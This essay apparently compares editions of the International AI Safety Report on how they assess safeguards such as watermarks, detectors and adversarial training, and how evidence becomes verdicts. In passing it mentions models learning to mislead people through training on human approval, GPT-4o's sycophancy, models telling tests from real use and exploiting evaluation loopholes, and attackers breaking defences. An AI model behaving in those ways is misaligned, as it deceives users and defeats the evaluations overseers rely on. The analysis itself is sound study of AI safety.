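
The evidence for progress has a similar weakness. The update lists advances since January 2025 in watermarks and cryptographic methods, file formats, and detectors. For watermarks, it describes two 2025 studies but gives no figures for either. One presents a way to verify an image's origin after compression and some kinds of editing, and the other spreads the statistical signal in text over several parts of the vocabulary. For detectors, it cites four papers, and only one dates from 2025, an evaluation by Pirogov and Artemev in which most detectors did badly. Another is the Binoculars paper from January 2024. A third, from 2023 and co-written by Bengio, presents no new detector but argues that companies should have to provide a detection mechanism before they release a generative model.

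The International AI Safety Report has described the results of one experiment on warning labels in different ways. Researchers showed people AI-generated videos of a public figure alongside real clips, and a warning label raised the share who could spot the fakes from 10.7% to 21.6%. The 2025 report's chapter on fake content presents this as a sign that labels have limited effect, since most people who saw a warning still failed. Its section on safeguards presents the same result as a sign that labels help. The 2026 report cites the same figures in support of "only a modest impact". Both readings are defensible, because the rate doubled but stayed low, and the differences in wording do not reflect new evidence.

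On watermarks and detectors, the report's editions mostly repeated the same hedged conclusion with newer citations. The January 2025 edition made a stronger claim for watermarks, that detection is nearly perfectly accurate on unaltered content. The November update slightly strengthened the case against them by adding forgery to removal as a weakness, and the 2026 summary table kept that addition. The 2026 edition dropped the accuracy claim without giving contrary evidence, although the z-score calculation used to detect watermarks has not changed. The omission is a loss for policymakers, who would learn more from being told both that a watermark on a text of a few hundred words is almost certain evidence if nobody has rewritten it, and that a cheap tool can remove it.

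The report's cautious wording on detectors stayed the same even as the evidence diverged by type of content. "Limited success rate" describes image and video detectors well, and may even overstate their performance. It is too harsh on the best text detectors of 2025, and it omits the 2025 report's warning about whose writing weaker detectors wrongly flag. The 2026 table states that performance varies across modalities (text, images, audio and video), which is the most accurate short statement on detectors in any edition. However, it does not specify which modalities have better detectors, which a school choosing a tool for essays or an election authority checking a video would need to know.

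The 2025 and 2026 editions also agree that some content does harm even when everyone knows it is fake, so more accurate detection would not prevent that harm. The 2025 edition gives the example of non-consensual intimate images, where proof of fabrication may not restore the victim's reputation or relationships. The 2026 edition gives the example of child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however clearly it is labelled.

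## How evidence becomes a verdict, and the overall judgment

The wording of some verdicts on individual safeguards differed between editions when the evidence had barely changed, while the wording of others stayed the same even though the evidence had changed considerably. The way the writers turn research into verdicts partly explains this, and it also shapes each edition's overall judgment of how well safeguards work.

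### Which research the writers can use

AI research moves faster than journal publication, so in May 2024 Bengio allowed sources without peer review and set out six criteria for a good source. It should make an original contribution, engage with the existing literature, discuss objections in good faith, describe its methods clearly, point out their limitations, and have influenced other scientists. In January 2025 Bengio kept the list almost word for word but called the items "indicators", which leaves the writers a little more room for judgment.

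The six criteria do not include independence or replication. A company's report on its own model could meet all six, while a team that repeated an old test and got a worse result might fall short on originality and influence. This matters for safeguards because the paper that introduces a defence is often the most favourable one about it. Influence also takes time to build. If the 2026 report used similar criteria, that may be one reason its summary table cites papers from 2023 and early 2024 for its verdicts on RLHF and adversarial training.

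The introduction to the interim report gives no cut-off date for evidence, and the report cites papers from May 2024, the month it came out. The 2025 report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024, and the 2026 report covers evidence from before December 2025. Each came out about two months after its cut-off. Between the 2025 report's cut-off and its publication, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, and Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished. The report has no similar note about safeguards, although figures on safeguards can go out of date just as fast.

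The Second Key Update appeared on 25 November 2025, within days of the cut-off for the 2026 report. It must have been finished somewhat earlier, but the 2026 report could probably draw on at most a few extra weeks of research.

### Who comments on the drafts

Bengio excluded private companies from the interim report "to avoid conflicts of interest". The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers and a few civil society organisations commented on it. He then invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition, since they do much of the research that the report cites. The 2025 report lists 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations as reviewers, and the 2026 report lists 18 and 30. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are on both lists, and OpenAI is only on the 2026 list. The Second Key Update lists no reviewing organisations, but it names three people who commented, including Leo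 Schwinn, who had broken the circuit-breaker defence.

Under the 2026 procedure, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and the company and civil society representatives. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", so a company can argue against a sentence about its own product but cannot veto it. The report does not record which comments led to changes, so readers cannot check how often such arguments succeed.

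The panel's influence is also limited. Its members helped to set the scope in 2024, but in the two most recent editions they gave "technical feedback only". The 2024 procedure let them record a disagreement that discussion had not resolved, and one of the 32 members did so. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland found the tone of the interim report too negative and asked for more coverage of AI's effects on society and of human-rights assessments. He did not dispute any verdict on a safeguard, though he said future editions should cover regulatory approaches along with technical solutions.

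The silence of the other 31 is only weak evidence that they agreed with every technical sentence, because they were commenting on a whole report in near-final form. The two later full reports have no section for differing views, so when the Second Key Update reports "significant disagreement" over whether current approaches are enough, readers can't tell who disagrees or why.

### How much rests on company research

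An asterisk in the reference lists marks company research, meaning work published by an AI company or a preprint with at least half its authors employed by one. The Second Key Update narrows this to for-profit companies. The rule misses some obvious cases. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the 2022 OpenAI paper that set out the method behind the company's early chatbots, has no asterisk in the interim report or the Second Key Update, presumably because it appeared at an academic conference.

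A count across three editions is possible for adversarial training. The rows for single claims cover only part of each passage. One paper on a public attack contest supports two of the claims in the Second Key Update.

| Edition | Passage or claim | Sources | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Whole passage on robustness | 22 | 5 |
| | Adversarial training is a principal method | 6 | 4 |
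| 2025 report | Whole passage on adversarial training | 18 | 6 |
| | Developers of major systems use it | 6 | 4 |
| Second Key Update | Whole passage, with its chart | 16 | 5 |
| | Researchers have improved it | 10 | 2 |
| | Attackers still succeed | 4 | 2 |
| | Attack success rates over time | 2 | 2 |

Company research makes up between 23% and 33% of the sources in each passage, which is less than the industry's dominance of the field might suggest. But it is concentrated in claims about what happens inside companies. In the interim report, four of the five company sources, which are marked with asterisks, support a single sentence, and two of those four are the technical reports on GPT-4 and Gemini. That is reasonable because a developer knows best which methods it uses, but it is a less neutral source on how well its products resist attack. The chart behind the ten-attempt figure relies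 entirely on company research.

Outsiders would find it hard to replace that evidence. Bengio noted in 2025 that some companies had given evaluators only several days with a new model before release, and that evaluators often lack access to a version of the model without refusal training.

Two of the four sources showing that attackers still succeed have an asterisk, so an asterisk doesn't mean a source favors safeguards. Sources without one can still come from people who worked on the report. Of the ten papers cited for improvements in adversarial training, two have asterisks, but the chair or a member of the writing group co-wrote five. A second symbol marking work by the chair and writing group would be at least as informative as the asterisk.

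### The overall judgment in four editions

| Edition | Judgment on safeguards as a whole | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "no currently known method provides strong assurances or guarantees against harm" | Can anyone promise safety? |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | The best approaches often have "highly significant limitations" | How serious are the weaknesses? |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Overall effectiveness "remains uncertain" | How much does anyone know? |
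| 2026 report, February 2026 | Safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts" | Do safeguards work everywhere? |

These four sentences describe different things, although they look like repeated measurements of the same thing. For example, a filter might stop every attack for a year even though its developer could not promise that it would stop the next one. The 2024 judgment would be true of that filter, but the 2026 judgment might not be.

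The 2025 report made the judgment's supporting detail firmer but its main sentence less absolute. In 2024, Bengio wrote that current methods "have not reliably prevented" even overtly harmful outputs in real-world contexts, which describes their track record. Eight months later, Bengio wrote that no current method "can" reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, which is a claim about what the methods are able to do. The 2025 summary also compared AI with other safety-critical fields, where engineers can estimate risks in numbers, but it added the qualifier "in many cases" to the main sentence.

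The Second Key Update broadened the subject beyond technical safeguards. In it, Bengio concluded that safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities but that their overall effectiveness remains uncertain. That conclusion also covers the safety frameworks that at least 12 companies have published, which are largely voluntary policies on testing and controlling their most capable models. Quoting it as a finding about filters or refusals is therefore a stretch.

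The 2026 report's overall judgment is the mildest, because it says only that safeguards are not reliable in every setting. That describes a safeguard that fails half the time in every setting as well as one that fails 2% of the time in a single setting. The 2025 judgment was much harsher, since it said that safeguards could not be relied on even in plain cases. Some softening is fair, because filters improved a great deal in 2025 and experts needed longer to break some models. However, the 2026 report is more pessimistic than the previous one about open-weight models, and its overall judgment does not reflect this.

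No edition defines a scale of confidence that would make these judgments comparable. The interim report's glossary, for example, does not define "typically". By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In 2024 Bengio hoped that the next edition would be more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research are. The 2025 report partly met this hope by listing evidence gaps, and the 2026 report added forecasts of how AI may develop, but neither attaches a level of confidence to its verdicts on safeguards.

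### Four causes of a changed sentence

A sentence may change between editions because of new research, a different scope, new lead writers, or the shortening of a long chapter into a summary. Not all of these causes were present between every pair of editions, which helps to tell them apart.

| Step | New research | Scope | Lead writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report to 2025 report | About seven months | Similar, with more on open-weight models | Same |
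| 2025 report to Second Key Update | Nearly a year | Only risk management, and only recent changes | New |
| Second Key Update to 2026 report | Probably a few weeks at most | A full report on emerging risks | Same |

New research is the best explanation for the 2025 warning that training on human approval can lead models to mislead people, since the lead writers were the same, the scope was similar, and they cited a new experiment. The verdict on open-weight models changed from "immature" to "fundamental limitations" in the last step, probably because the writers chose a stronger phrase for much the same evidence.

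The overall judgment could have become more favorable because the report's scope narrowed, even if no safeguard improved. In the interim report, the heading about strong assurances introduces four points, on training, monitoring, bias and privacy. The 2026 edition focuses more narrowly on emerging risks and leaves out bias and privacy. The interim report was pessimistic about both, judging that bias is very hard to prevent entirely and finding that existing privacy tools struggle to scale to large models.

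The effect of new lead writers is the hardest to detect, because the change coincided with nearly a year of new research and a move to a much shorter format. The handover was also gradual. The Second Key Update lists Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who led the first two editions, as interim leads for the 2026 report, and they were later listed as consultants to it.

Compression is the easiest cause to see, because it can be observed within one document, with everything else fixed. For example, the summary box in the Second Key Update presents an attempt as a result. It states that improved techniques "correct biased human feedback", but in the body Bengio wrote only that recent work "has explored ways to detect and correct misleading patterns" in that feedback.

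A chapter can also be worded more strongly than the summary. The key points of the 2025 chapter on training state that current methods "inadvertently cause models to mislead humans", while the executive summary has the weaker "may inadvertently incentivise". The chapter also refers to unsafe "actions" where the executive summary has "outputs". That difference matters for an AI agent, which can send an email or delete a file as well as write text. Comparisons between editions should therefore match body with body and summary with summary.

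### What shared measurements could settle

In the Second Key Update, Bengio attributed the uncertainty to researchers having few shared metrics and methods for judging how mature safeguards are and how they perform in real use over time. Developers also release models so quickly that safeguards are hard to test under realistic conditions before the models change. The update cites an OECD study of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks. Few of them disclosed their full methods or checked systematically whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

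The diagnosis fits the evidence on prompt injection, where companies use different tests or publish none. Shared metrics would show which products resist attack better and whether they are improving, but not whether current safeguards are sufficient. Suppose a filter stops 99% of 10,000 harmful requests, so that 100 get through. A government might accept that if the requests are for phishing emails, but probably not if they are for help with a pathogen. The filter's success rate is the same in both cases, so whether it is sufficient depends on how much harm people will tolerate. The Second Key Update lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a weakness of company frameworks, but its conclusion attributes the uncertainty to measurement alone.

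A shared test could also become less informative as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Every developer could then run the same test and get a result that does not predict how its model behaves with customers.

### Judging parts and judging the whole

A week after the 2025 report came out, Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objected to its whole approach. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades. His argument runs as follows:

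1. A system includes the people who operate it, the organisation around them and the rules they follow, as well as the model and its software.
2. Accidents often come from interactions between these parts, so safety belongs to the whole system and not to any one part.
3. The report mostly judges techniques by whether a model's outputs become more reliable, and reliability is a property of a part.
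4. Better outputs therefore cannot by themselves show that anything is safe.

Dobbe supports the third and fourth steps with two examples. An accurate face recognition system can do great harm when used to persecute a group, so reliability is not sufficient for safety. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots have fresh measurements and training for sudden changes, so perfect reliability is not necessary either. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, because nobody can set safety requirements for a product without knowing where people will use it. For many safety-critical uses, he would choose simpler models.

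Several cases in this field support him. An email that forwards ten invoices is harmless as text, and only the setting makes it theft. OpenAI fixed the sycophancy in GPT-4o by withdrawing the update, not by any training method, so a verdict on RLHF alone would leave out the fix.

But Dobbe's objection is weaker for outputs that are dangerous almost anywhere, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. For these outputs, a filter's failure rate gives a government much of what it needs to know. An analysis of a whole system also needs figures for its parts, just as an airline needs to know how often the forecasts are wrong before it can decide how much training its pilots need. So the objection is a good reason not to treat verdicts on techniques as verdicts on safety, but it doesn't justify leaving them out.

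The 2026 report accepts part of Dobbe's case, stating that the impact of safeguards depends on the sociotechnical context, meaning the people and institutions around a system as well as its technology. The 2025 report had already observed that "systems are not deployed in a vacuum". Dobbe credited that edition with recognising the need for system safety, but complained that its executive summary left the point out.

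The series has since moved closer to Dobbe's views in other ways. The 2026 edition has a section on societal resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of that edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, who co-wrote a paper with him on analysing hazards across whole AI systems, was a core writer.

None of this fully answers him, because the summary table still rates 17 techniques one at a time, without naming a setting for any of them. A fuller answer would take a particular use, such as an assistant that reads patients' emails in a hospital, and assess the filter together with the staff who approve the assistant's actions and the procedure for switching the assistant off. A report for more than 30 governments could do this for two or three uses, though not for every one.
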